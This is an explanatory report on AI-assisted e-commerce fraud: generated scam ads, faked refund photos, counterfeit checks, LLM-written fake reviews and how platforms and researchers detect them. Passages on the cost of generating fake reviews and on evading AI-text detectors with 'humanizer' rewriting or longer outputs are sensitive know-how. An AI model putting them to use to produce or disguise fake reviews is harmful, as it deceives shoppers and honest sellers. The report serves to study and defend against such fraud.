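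Other figures have similar problems. Tuoi Tre News reported that 43% of Americans in an October 2026 survey said AI-generated advertisements had duped them. The Better Business Bureau, a North American organisation that collects consumer complaints, received 4,312 scam reports mentioning AI in 2026 by late November, up from 1,855 in 2025, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Ads Are Flooding Black Friday With Fake Gifts*. The increase could mean that there were more AI scams, or that more people had heard of them and used the term.

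The security company Scamwise reported AI-generated content in 74% of the suspected scam shops it analysed, according to The Atlanta Focal's *AI Is Making Fake Online Stores Harder to Spot This Holiday Season* (2026). This seems more direct than surveying shoppers, but the figure needs a comparison with honest shops, where the share may also be high because millions of legitimate sellers now use AI to write their listings.

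Netcraft detected 110% more fake shops in October 2024 than in August, SC Media reported, but Will Barnes, an engineer at the company, told E-Commerce Times that the company sees a rise every year before the holidays. The October figure still exceeded the previous peak, from November 2023. Language models could explain part of that increase, but so could more advertising, cheaper shop software or better detection. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI.

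Tia Evans kept seeing advertisements for a heated, heavily decorated robe on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and trusted them because they appeared so often. She paid more than $200 for four robes in October 2026. The website soon went offline and the seller stopped answering, according to Tuoi Tre News. Other advertisements suggested that H&M's shops stocked the robes, but H&M said it had never sold them.

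Some of the old warning signs remain, on Malwarebytes' own evidence, although Mark Beare, who runs its consumer business, says that signs such as odd images and bad grammar are gone. The company's article *Before you buy an advent calendar, check these warning signs* (Dasic, 2026), published a week before the survey, found copied shop designs, false urgency and contradictory product claims on suspicious sites.

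### Photographs offered as proof

Buyers can also use generated photographs to claim refunds. A customer who receives a broken mug usually sends the seller a photograph and gets a refund. If the item is cheap or perishable, the seller often doesn't ask for it back, because returning it would cost more than it is worth. The photograph is then the only evidence, and a dishonest customer with an intact mug can now generate a picture of a broken one in seconds.

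In December 2025, *Wired* described a case in which a customer asked a Chinese seller of live crabs for a refund and sent videos showing most of the crabs dead. The seller noticed that the number of male and female crabs changed from one video to the next, and that one crab had too many legs. Police concluded that the customer had fabricated the videos and detained the customer for eight days. A seller who knew less about crabs would probably have given the refund. *Wired* also quoted an estimate by Forter, a company that sells fraud detection, that the use of AI-doctored images in refund claims had risen by more than 15% since the start of the year. Forter can only count the images it catches, and it benefits if the problem looks serious.

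Damage claims between hosts and guests involve larger sums. In August 2025 the Guardian reported on a London academic who rented a flat in Manhattan through Airbnb and left early. The host claimed that she had caused more than £12,000 of damage and submitted photographs, including some of a cracked coffee table. Airbnb reviewed the pictures and told her to pay £5,314. She pointed out that the damage to the table looked different from one photograph to another. After the newspaper contacted Airbnb, the company accepted her appeal, and it later apologised and refunded the full cost of her stay. The differences suggest that somebody altered the pictures, but that person could have used ordinary editing software rather than generative AI.

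Fake photographs also make it harder to believe a host whose table really is cracked, since a guest can say that the picture is fake. A seller can protect itself by asking for the broken mug back, but then honest customers have to post theirs too. Platforms can also rely less on the photograph and more on the account that sent it. Amazon looks for refund fraud with software that maps links between accounts, orders and behaviour, which might flag a customer who reports broken mugs every month, whatever the photographs look like.

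### Checking the seller and the goods

AI affects some marketplace defences against counterfeits more than others. One defence is the brand registry, which gives a platform something to compare listings with. Brand owners that record their trademarks with Amazon's Brand Registry can search for infringing listings and report them. Under another programme, Project Zero, approved brands can take listings down themselves. Amazon also scans the text, logos and images of new listings before they go live, and uses models that analyse words, pictures and prices together. These checks should catch some reworded listings, because a counterfeiter who changes the description still has to show something that looks like the product.

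Amazon says that, for one new product that went viral, its system blocked infringing listings eight days before the brand owner shared its intellectual property with the company. Amazon also reports that in 2025 it blocked more than 99.9% of suspected infringing listings before a brand had to find and report them, compared with more than 99% in 2024.

The change could mean that the filters got ten times better, or that counterfeiters made many more crude attempts. Suppose brands have to report 10,000 listings that got past the filters. If counterfeiters tried to post a million, Amazon blocked 99% of them. If AI helps them try ten million and 10,000 still get through, Amazon has blocked 99.9%, yet shoppers see as many counterfeits as before. Neither year's figure includes listings that both Amazon and the brand missed.

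Amazon's other figures don't settle the question. It seized more than 15 million counterfeit products in both 2024 and 2025, but the number seized depends on how hard Amazon looks as well as on how many counterfeits there are. The total number of counterfeiters and other offenders it has pursued since 2020 rose from 24,000 to 32,000. Amazon's report describes the company's own AI at length but does not estimate how many counterfeiters use AI.

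Identity checks apply to the seller's account instead of the listing. New sellers must provide government identification, bank statements and proof of address, and Amazon checks some documents for forgery. Laws in the United States and the European Union also require marketplaces to identify traders. Better image generators could make forged documents more convincing, but sellers can already get around identity checks by renting a real person's identity. Amazon therefore monitors accounts after they open and sometimes verifies them again.

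The strongest checks are on the goods themselves. Brands in Amazon's Transparency programme put a unique code on every unit, and Amazon has verified more than 2.7 billion units this way. A language model cannot supply a valid code for a counterfeit handbag, however convincingly it describes the bag. The programme covers only the more than 90,000 brands that have enrolled, and it does not protect people who buy from ghost stores.

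If a product has no code, somebody has to buy it and inspect it. Brand owners and investigators make these test purchases and keep the parcel as evidence against the seller. A good counterfeit may pass inspection by eye, so Amazon also has a laboratory that measures products precisely to find small differences.

Test purchases also work on advertisements, because they show what the seller actually sends, which cannot be learned from the advertisement alone. Maggie McGaugh, who makes videos in Dallas, orders gifts that she has seen in AI-generated advertisements and opens them on Instagram. She buys mainly through Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, because it refunds orders that do not arrive. She told Tuoi Tre News that most of the items are smaller, dimmer or flimsier than advertised. She chooses products that already look suspicious, so her results are not representative of advertisements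 in general.

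## Fake reviews written by language models

Publishing a fake review requires text and an account to post it from. In the refund scheme that Oak and Shafiq reconstructed, paid reviewers supplied both. A language model supplies only the text. Its usefulness for faking reviews depends on how much of the previous cost came from writing them, and on whether readers notice the difference between generated and human-written text.

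### What the model needs

Language models can write convincing reviews from very little information and without any experience of the product. Before ChatGPT existed, a team at Aalto University in Finland trained a model to write restaurant reviews from a star rating, the restaurant's name, its city and state, and a few tags for the kind of food. People mistook up to 60% of the fake reviews for real ones.

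Today's chatbots can write fake reviews without special training, and a seller already has the product's name, features and price in the listing. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach generated more than 78,000 reviews of local businesses by giving their models little more than a rating, a tone and a one- or two-sentence summary of someone's experience.

Style is harder to fake, because chatbots by default write more neatly than customers do. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-text detection, told ABC News that AI-written reviews tend to be long and highly structured, with empty phrases such as "game-changer". In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and found that they averaged 30 words and that more than half contained misspellings. A chatbot will write in that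 style if asked, so the signs Pangram describes are less likely to expose people who give it that instruction.

### What a thousand reviews cost

AI companies charge business customers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) lists the prices that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, charged in 2023 and 2024. In July 2024, its small model GPT-4o mini cost $0.00015 per thousand input tokens and $0.0006 per thousand output tokens.

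The average review on Trustpilot has 33 words, or about 45 tokens. If the seller also sends the model 500 tokens of product details and instructions for each review, a thousand reviews cost about 10 cents. With the larger GPT-4o, they would have cost about $1.70 at August 2024 prices.

A review with Amazon's "verified purchase" mark still requires an order, whether a person or a language model writes it. If the product sells for $15 to $40, a thousand verified reviews require $15,000 to $40,000 in refunds. The agents' average commission of $4.42 per review adds about $4,400.

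The seller recovers part of the refund, because Amazon passes on the reviewer's payment after taking its cut. If a $25 pillow costs $6 to make and $5 to deliver, and Amazon keeps $4, each review costs the seller about $19, including the agent's commission. AI saves the reviewer a few minutes of typing and might save the seller any bonus for a long review.

On a site that does not require a purchase, a seller of fake reviews doesn't need to buy the product but still needs accounts to post from. Finance Magnates found a website charging $3,997 for a thousand Trustpilot reviews. If a model wrote them all for 10 cents, the text would account for about 1/40,000 of that price. The customer is paying mostly for accounts that look like they belong to real people and for someone to post from them.

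AI can also make it easier to build a credible account, which is largely a history of plausible reviews. Yelp gives an "Elite" badge to reviewers after its staff vet the quantity and quality of their reviews each year. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told ABC News that many of the AI-written reviews he found on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to earn that badge. Kay Dean, a former federal criminal investigator who runs the watchdog Fake Review Watch, said fraudsters want it because it makes their profiles look more realistic.

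Some people who post fake reviews need only the text, as the Singapore car-detailing firm did because it already had its customers' details. Free apps are also easy to review falsely, since the reviewer can install one without anyone paying or refunding anything. In August 2024 the software company DoubleVerify reported a significant increase in phone and television apps with AI-written reviews, and said many of the reviews were meant to lure people into installing apps that hijacked devices or ran advertisements constantly.

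AI changes the economics of fake reviews most where posting a review requires no purchase and accounts are cheap to get. It has the least effect on verified reviews of physical goods, because someone still has to buy the product.

### A test with fifty reviews

Generated reviews are useful only if readers accept them as real. To test whether they do, Meng and colleagues drew 25 reviews at random from their Amazon sample and had o1, an OpenAI model, write 25 more from the details of home and kitchen products. They based the instructions on what they had learned about real reviews, including the mistakes in them. The human-written reviews averaged 36 words, and the generated ones averaged 66 because a few were very long.

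The study recruited 300 UK adults, chosen to match the national population by age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed the 288 who gave complete answers. Each participant imagined working in Amazon's quality assurance department and read all 50 reviews in random order, alongside the product information. They marked each review as human-written or AI-generated and rated their confidence.

They were right 50.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They judged 66% of the human-written reviews and 64% of the generated ones to be human-written.

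Few of the 288 participants seem to have been good judges. Their individual scores had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, compared with the roughly 7 expected if everyone had guessed. Younger participants did slightly better, but people who knew language models well did not, and neither did people who took longer over each review. Average confidence was 67%, well above average accuracy, and the confident participants were no more accurate than the others.

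The participants judged only who wrote each review, not whether it was honest. Nobody checked whether the 25 human-written reviews were paid for, so some could have been.

### Distrust of praise

Participants consistently suspected positive reviews of being machine-generated, which Meng and colleagues call "scepticism bias". Among the generated reviews, those with more stars were easier to catch, with a correlation of 0.75 between the star rating and the share of people who classified the review correctly. Among the human-written reviews the correlation was −0.72, so people were wrong more often about those with more stars.

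A person who rejects every glowing review will catch all the generated praise, but will also reject sincere praise and believe most complaints, including invented ones. This habit looks like skill if one looks only at the generated praise.

Two other studies also found that people struggle to tell generated reviews from human ones. In *Genuine or Fake?* (Fröhnel and colleagues, 2025), 151 consumers made 906 judgements and were right 53.2% of the time. They did worst on negative generated reviews. In *Convincingness of AI-Generated Restaurant Reviews* (Tuomi, Zainal Abidin and colleagues, 2025), about half of 800 judgements were correct. Participants in the second study generally trusted negative reviews more than positive ones, whether a person or a model had written them.

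Distrusting praise is a sensible enough rule for everyday shopping, since brokers mostly sell five-star reviews and few buyers have heard of anyone selling one-star reviews. But a business could exploit that rule by posting fake negative reviews of a rival.

### Asking a chatbot instead

In a second study, Meng and colleagues asked seven leading models of early 2025, including o1, ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1, whether each of the same 50 reviews was real. Each model judged each review three times, in separate sessions so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

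None of the seven models beat 50% accuracy at telling real reviews from fake ones, and the worst scored 36%. Grok 3 reached 50% by marking every review as real. The o1 model had written the 25 fakes, yet it identified them in only one of 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 caught 31% of the fakes but also marked 61% of the human-written reviews as fake. Overall, the models caught 9% of the fakes, compared with 36% for the human participants, and gave an average confidence of 86%.

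Meng and colleagues call the tendency to accept nearly every review as real "veracity bias". They suggest that it arises because people wrote most of the models' training data, so "real" is usually the safer guess. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The models also seemed to treat length and detail as signs of authenticity. Longer reviews were easier for them to classify correctly when written by people but harder when generated, so a fraudster could evade detection by generating longer reviews.

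Veracity bias, the tendency to judge reviews as real, would be hard to notice in ordinary use. If one review in twenty is fake, a chatbot that labels them all real is right 95% of the time but detects none of the fake ones.

Newer models have replaced all seven and may detect fakes better, though they may also write better ones. The result applies to general chatbots answering a plain question. Detectors trained for the purpose can do much better on the kinds of text they were trained on, as Schäfer and colleagues found with theirs.

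### How far the result carries

The study collected 14,400 human judgements, but they all concern the same 50 texts, so a different 25 reviews from o1 could have been easier or harder to detect. All the products came from one category, and one model wrote all the fakes under careful instructions. A seller who posts a chatbot's first output would probably get caught more often.

The participants also saw no account information. On Amazon they could have checked the reviewer's other reviews, the date, and whether the purchase was verified, any of which might have exposed a fake. But the researchers had told them to look for AI, a warning shoppers usually don't get. The missing information could have made fakes harder to spot than on Amazon, and the warning could have made them easier to spot. The study cannot show which effect was larger.

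Other researchers have reached similar results with other texts, which makes the 50-review sample less of a worry. In *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products*, Salminen, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found the same gap between people and software using GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model, to generate Amazon-style reviews. A classifier trained for the task identified the fakes almost perfectly, while human raters did significantly worse and agreed with one another less.

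In *The Turing test of online reviews*, Kovács (2024) tested whether people could tell restaurant reviews written by GPT-4 from those written by humans. He took 100 Yelp reviews from 2019, before such models could have written them, and had GPT-4 write 100 similar ones with typos and capital letters for emphasis. He offered participants a bonus for classifying at least 16 of 20 reviews correctly. Only six of the 151 earned it, according to AAU's *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can*, a reprint of an article from Yale, where Kovács teaches.

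Six winners is a poor result, but guessing alone would have produced about one, so a few people may have had some real ability. In a second experiment, participants recognised the generated reviews only about a third of the time, and they were more confident when they mistook a generated review for a human one. Meng's participants had a similar recognition rate a year later.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) gathers 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to distinguish AI text, pictures or voices from human ones. Only two of its 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above chance. Ramos found just two tests on reviews, those of Fröhnel and Tuomi, so there is still little evidence on whether people can detect reviews written by the latest models.

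Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that 1,054 participants could not reliably tell news writing by six language models from human writing. This was true even of small models that anyone can download and run, so people who write fake reviews do not need an account with a leading AI company, and a ban by one of those companies would not stop them.

Practice may help some readers. In a study of suspicious book reviewers, Dibia cites an experiment in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%, but also a study in which people who used language models daily for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Kovács and Meng found no benefit from familiarity with AI. The difference is most likely due to length, because an experienced reader has hundreds of words in which to notice a pattern in an article, but only 33 in the average Trustpilot review.

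### Readers punish the label

People dislike the idea of AI-written text even when they cannot recognise it. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, showed participants human-written and generated reviews with labels that were sometimes false. Participants rated reviews labelled as written by ChatGPT as less useful and less persuasive, even when a person had written them. Generated reviews labelled as written by a person did as well as human-written ones.

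In the second experiment, some participants also learned that the review described a "verified in-person experience". For them, the penalty for AI use largely disappeared, which suggests that readers mainly object to the possibility that the experience was made up. This makes a verified mark more valuable to an honest customer who used ChatGPT to correct their spelling, but paid reviewers can get the mark too.

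Knight and colleagues also examined hundreds of thousands of real reviews of San Francisco restaurants on Yelp and of cameras and related products on Amazon. Reviews that an AI-text detector flagged received fewer "useful" or "helpful" votes from other users. This seems odd if readers can't tell AI reviews from human ones, but these reviews date from 2023 or earlier, when people using ChatGPT probably did less to disguise it than researchers do in a laboratory. The detector may also flag stiff human prose, which readers would find unhelpful anyway. When Knight and colleagues showed 50 of these reviews to participants, the participants' suspicions agreed only modestly with the detector's results.

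The penalty on Yelp fell on reviewers without an Elite badge and was about zero for those with one. This helps explain why someone would have a chatbot write dozens of restaurant reviews to get the badge.

### Signs of fake complaints

If readers doubt complaints least, dishonest sellers may gain the most by using language models to write fake complaints about competitors. They may also be less likely to be caught, since fake praise points to the business that benefits, while a fake complaint could have come from any of the victim's rivals.

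Lerman and colleagues looked for evidence of fake reviews written by language models in 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They compared the seven days before and after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices, released a model or did both. Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it can link it to a confirmed transaction or experience. Because fake reviews are more likely to be unverified, the researchers used verified reviews as a baseline for how ratings would have changed without the price cuts and releases.

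After the ten dates, the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points more among unverified reviews than among verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points more. The average unverified rating fell by about 0.02 stars relative to the average verified rating. The shift was strongest three to five days after the announcement.

The change followed the four dates on which OpenAI only released a new model, while the four on which it only cut prices had little effect. This makes sense given the costs. At OpenAI's March 2023 prices, GPT-3.5 could write a thousand reviews for about $1.10. Halving that would save 55 cents for someone paying thousands of dollars for accounts, but a model that writes more convincing complaints might be worth switching to.

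Companies with the fewest and the most reviews saw the largest changes. A small company is an obvious target, since a few bad reviews can lower its rating. The motive for targeting a company with thousands of reviews is less clear, although Lerman and colleagues suggest that a rival could gain by taking even a small fraction of its customers.

The evidence is indirect, since the data do not show who wrote any of the reviews. A wave of generated text might also have changed the number of reviews, their length or the similarity of their wording, but none of these changed significantly. The sample covers more than 72,000 companies but only ten dates, and any other event that made unverified reviews across the site more negative in one of those weeks would look the same.

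Trustpilot's own screening could also have affected the result. The company removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and the researchers saw only the rest. If its software catches fake praise more easily than fake complaints, the remaining reviews would become more negative after a new model came out, even if businesses were using the model to write both.

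## How fake and AI-written reviews are detected

Platforms can look for fake reviews by examining the text or the accounts that posted it. Text detectors estimate from the wording alone whether a language model wrote a review. Behavioural detectors use records such as when an account posted, what else it reviewed and who else reviewed the same products. Generative AI has weakened textual evidence more than behavioural evidence, because it makes review text almost free to produce while believable accounts still cost money.

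### Training a text detector

A text detector learns from many examples of writing correctly labeled as human or AI. Schäfer and colleagues took their human examples from Google Maps reviews posted before 2018, when hardly anybody could have generated one with AI. Their AI examples were the 78,000 generated reviews, which six models had written from summaries of human ones, so the two sets described similar experiences. If the human reviews were about restaurants and the AI reviews about phones, a detector might learn to tell restaurants from phones instead of human writing from AI writing.

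The team also tried to disguise the AI reviews. They asked the models to rewrite some drafts to include spelling and grammar mistakes, and used software to swap words and add typos in others.

They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model released in 2019, to tell the two kinds apart. It gives each review a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that AI is more likely to have written it. A training program compared each score with the correct label and adjusted the model slightly to reduce the error, going through all the training reviews five times. The team trained on 70% of the reviews, used 15% to choose the best version and kept the last 15% for a final test.

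No one specifies which features the model should use. When the team later compared the AI reviews with the human ones, the AI reviews had a more varied vocabulary, more punctuation and about eight more distinct adjectives per review, even though they had been disguised.

### Choosing the threshold

AI detectors score each review and flag those above a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, they wrongly flag fewer human reviews but miss more AI-written ones. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI imitations of them. Raising the threshold for Pangram's detector from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the share of human passages it wrongly flagged from 0.1% to zero, but raised the share of passages by Google's Gemini that it missed from 1.4% to 3.8%.

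The sample included 200 human Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words. At thresholds chosen for each detector, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, Originality.ai 1.7% and GPTZero 2.4%. The free detector wrongly flagged 31%. Like Schäfer's detector, it is a RoBERTa model, but its makers trained it on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, so the difference between the two comes largely from their training examples.

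These figures are less precise than they look. Pangram's 0.5% is one review in 200, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3%. Jabarian and Imas also chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they measured the errors, which makes every detector look more accurate than it is.

One recommended way to set an AI detector's threshold is to decide what false positive rate is tolerable, choose the threshold that meets it, and then see how much AI text gets through. A review site can do this with its reviews from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nearly all of which people must have written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used this approach on essays by university applicants. Both detectors it tested rarely flagged the old essays as AI. However, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers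 also counted essays it labelled "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts.

### What an F1 score of 99.98% means

On the reviews that Schäfer and colleagues had kept for the final test, their detector achieved an F1 score of 99.98%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged reviews that AI really wrote, with recall, the share of AI-written reviews that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

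F1 combines a detector's precision and recall into one score that stays close to the lower of the two. If a detector flags only one of 100 AI-written reviews and no human ones, its precision is 100% and its recall is 1%. The ordinary average of the two is about 50%, but F1 is about 2%.

The same detector did much worse on RAID, a public benchmark containing several kinds of human and AI text. Its F1 score was 41% on film reviews, 36% on news and 30% on Reddit posts.

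These scores appear to be averages of two F1 scores, one for AI text and one for human text. That would explain why the paper's detector scored 99.98% overall but only about 50% on human reviews alone. When a test contains only human reviews, wrongly flagging even one as AI makes the F1 score for AI text zero, so even an almost perfect detector averages just under 50%.

If this reading is right, the detector caught every film review in RAID by ChatGPT and GPT-4 but only about 5% of those by GPT-2. Missing GPT-2's reviews matters little, since no seller today has a reason to use that model. But the detector also wrongly flagged about 12% of the human film reviews, after making almost no such mistakes on Google Maps reviews. A platform that bought a detector trained on text from other sources could wrongly accuse many honest customers.

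### New kinds of text and new models

When Schäfer and colleagues trained a detector on RAID's news articles and tested it on Google reviews, it labelled every review as AI-written, including those written by people. Broader training seems to fix this, because a detector trained on all four kinds of text scored above 95% on each. Large platforms have millions of their own reviews to train on.

Detectors work better on text from a new language model than on a new kind of text. Schäfer's detector was not trained on writing by Grok 4, Qwen3 or Phi-4, but still scored above 99% on reviews they generated. However, the researchers gave these models the same set of instructions as the original six, and a real seller would use different ones. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of many detectors, one detector trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions still worked well on five other models'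 answers, while another did little better than guessing on answers from a different collection.

Detectors still do worse in some cases on text from models they were not trained on. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) trained detectors on peer reviews, in which scientists assess one another's papers. When the researchers left Llama 3.1 out of the training data, a RoBERTa detector caught as few as 87.5% of that model's reviews. When they left out a Qwen model instead, the detector wrongly flagged 11.5% of the human reviews that AI had only polished, up from 1.4%. A platform cannot know in advance which of these errors a new model will cause. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) points out that new models also appear too quickly for anyone to collect sample reviews from all of them.

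Sellers can also try to evade detection. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to get past detectors. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most categories, and Originality.ai missed up to 21% of the shorter ones. Pangram still caught nearly all the long passages and most of the short ones.

### Why short reviews are hard

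A detector adds up many small hints. If each word raised the odds that AI wrote the text by 10% on average, the odds would rise 23-fold after 33 words, the average length of a Trustpilot review, and nearly 14,000-fold after 100 words. Neighbouring words are not independent, so real evidence accumulates more slowly, but a long review still provides far more evidence than a short one. "Great product, fast delivery" provides almost none, because customers and chatbots both write such phrases.

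Detectors already missed some reviews written by GPT-2. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) examined 100 generated Amazon reviews that a RoBERTa detector had mistaken for human ones. Of these, 73 were fluent enough to confuse people, and 27 of those 73 were very short, with a median of 24 words.

Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of 1.9% for Pangram and 3.0% for GPTZero on Amazon reviews of under 50 words. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these short texts. Schäfer's detector did better, scoring at least 99.4% on reviews of 20 to 100 words, but those reviews closely resembled its training data.

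### General chatbots have improved

Training and review length probably explain why Schäfer's detector did much better than the seven chatbots that Meng and colleagues tested in early 2025. The detector was trained on tens of thousands of labelled reviews similar to those it was tested on, most of them much longer than Meng's. The chatbots were given no examples, and no one had adjusted a threshold to correct their tendency to answer "real".

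General-purpose language models have become much better at recognising AI-generated text. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on the same 1,000 human texts and 15,000 generated ones, most of them meant to be 150 to 300 words long. The models from 2023 and early 2024 were right 52% of the time on average because they called nearly everything human. The 2026 models averaged about 94%. Models had no consistent advantage in recognising their own writing.

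Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that the newest models match the best detectors trained for the task. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram's current detector, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. In 2024, GPT-4o performed close to chance. Gemini can also explain its reasons, which a platform could show to a reviewer who appeals.

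The texts in this study averaged 751 words. Neither study shows how well the newest models recognise a 33-word product review that a seller had a chatbot write with deliberate typos.

### How many flags are correct

Even a low false positive rate can cause many wrong accusations if humans wrote most of the reviews. Suppose a site has a million reviews and AI wrote 3% of them. A detector that catches 90% of AI-written reviews correctly flags 27,000 of the 30,000. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,700 of the 970,000 human-written reviews, so only 74% of its flags are correct. The table shows how this share changes with the false positive rate.

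| False positive rate | Human reviews wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 970 | 97% |
| 0.5% | 4,850 | 85% |
| 1% | 9,700 | 74% |
| 1.87% | 18,139 | 60% |
| 9.24% | 89,628 | 23% |

The more exact figure for Pangram on Amazon reviews of under 50 words is 1.87%. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reported the 9.24% figure for Originality.ai and warned that, at that rate, most flagged text would be human-written. Pangram competes with Originality.ai, which did much better in Jabarian and Imas's independent test a year later.

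A detector's F1 score also depends on the share of reviews that are AI-written. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, F1 is 94% if half the reviews are AI-written, as in a typical test set, but 81% if only 3% are.

People who write many reviews are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. If the false positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, someone who has honestly written 100 reviews has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag. A site that suspended accounts after a single flag would lose many of its most active reviewers.

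The same arithmetic can correct an estimate of how common AI-written reviews are. Write q for the share of reviews flagged, d for the detection rate, f for the false positive rate and p for the true share that AI wrote. The flagged share is made up of correct and wrong flags, so q = pd + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

In the example, the detector flags 36,700 of a million reviews, or 3.67%. Subtracting the 1% false positive rate and dividing by 89% gives the true share of AI-written reviews, 3%. This correction depends heavily on the false positive rate used. With the same flagged share, a rate of 0.5% would imply that 3.5% of reviews are AI-written, and a rate of 2% would imply 1.9%.

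### Honest reviews that a chatbot has polished

Even a perfect AI-text detector would not reliably identify fake reviews. It would flag a customer who had ChatGPT write a review of a meal they had eaten, and it would miss the paid reviewers surveyed by Oak and Shafiq, who wrote their positive reviews themselves.

Customers who use AI to correct their language are the most likely to have genuine reviews wrongly flagged. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of research papers from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have helped write them. Pangram flagged none of the originals. After AI had lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero flagged 38%, although the ideas and findings were still the researchers' own. If the same holds for reviews, a customer who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in a complaint has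 a good chance of being flagged.

Amazon and Trustpilot allow AI help with genuine reviews, so flagging a review as AI-written is at most a reason to look at the account. Yelp's rules are stricter, and there a flag is evidence of a possible breach.

Text detectors also struggle with fakes written by people because paid reviewers have a financial incentive to sound authentic, according to Brett Hollenbeck, a UCLA economist who studies fake reviews (*How can we spot fake product reviews?*, Nautilus). He and his colleagues looked for evidence that is harder to fake.

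### Products that share reviewers

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, set out to identify products whose sellers buy reviews, rather than individual fake reviews. Most earlier researchers lacked reviews they knew to be fake, and relied on ones written for experiments or already removed by a platform. This team collected evidence from Facebook, where it found about 23 groups trading in fake reviews on an average day, each with about 16,000 members. Research assistants randomly sampled about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for reviews. For comparison, the team added 2,714 competing products that appeared near these in Amazon's search results.

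The team then built a network linking any two products that share a reviewer. Products without fake reviews seldom share many reviewers. Amazon's home and kitchen category had 65,000 products, 11 million reviews and 6.1 million reviewers, or fewer than two reviews per reviewer. If those reviews were spread evenly, only about one pair of products in 500 would share a reviewer. A broker, however, sends the same few hundred or few thousand people to review one client's product after another.

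The team calculated four measures for each product. Degree counts the reviewers a product shares with other products. Eigenvector centrality is high if a product shares reviewers with products that themselves share many. PageRank is similar, but a connection to a product with many other connections counts for less. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among a product's neighbours, the products it shares reviewers with, that also share reviewers with each other. If a neck pillow shares reviewers with a cable, a lamp and a robot vacuum, these neighbours form three pairs. If two of the pairs also share reviewers, the pillow's coefficient is two thirds.

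Finally, the team trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with other kinds of evidence for comparison:

| Evidence used | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% | 82% |
| Ratings, timing and similar records | 75% | 14% | 81% |
| Words of the reviews | 56% | 7% | 77% |
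| Pictures | 34% | 21% | 60% |
| Everything together | 83% | 12% | 86% |

The records in the second row included the share of five-star ratings and the gaps between reviews, since a burst of reviews after a long gap may mean that a seller has paid for a batch. These records performed almost as well as the network measures, but a broker can avoid bursts at no extra cost by spreading reviews over several weeks. Evading the network measures is expensive because the broker has to recruit more people and use each of them less often.

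A false positive rate of 16% would be far too high for automatic bans. The true rate may be lower, because some of the comparison products could have bought reviews in groups that the team did not watch. Those products came from search results where many sellers presumably faced the same temptation to buy reviews.

The team also tried the method on the whole home and kitchen category, where products were unlabelled. An algorithm sorted the products into 20 groups by their network measures and other records. According to the classifier, two of these groups had only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of the likely review buyers. This is weaker evidence than the first test, because the classifier relies on the same measures that formed the groups. The result still suggests where a platform without labelled data could start looking.

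He and colleagues collected these data in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT, but the method does not depend on wording, so it should work just as well on chatbot-written reviews. It would miss the reviews that the Singapore car-detailing firm wrote under its own customers' names, since those customers had no reason to appear together elsewhere. It could also wrongly flag honest groups, such as products in Amazon's Vine programme, which probably share reviewers too, so a detector would have to allow for this.

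Harsh penalties could also invite sabotage. If Amazon banned every seller it caught buying fake reviews, a seller could get a competitor banned by buying fake praise for it. He et al. therefore suggest that Amazon push suspected products further down the search results. This would cancel out the benefit of the fake reviews and do less damage when the suspicion is wrong.

### How Amazon screens reviews

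Amazon describes a system that combines many of these signals. The company says software checks each review before publication, and most appear immediately. If Amazon is confident that a review is fake, it blocks or removes the review and may close the account or sue. Human investigators look into the doubtful ones.

Amazon's software checks the reviewer's history, reports of abuse from customers and whether the seller has recently paid for advertising. A burst of reviews after an advertising campaign may be innocent, but an outsider who sees only the burst cannot tell whether it is. Amazon also uses language models to look for signs that a reviewer received a gift card or a free product.

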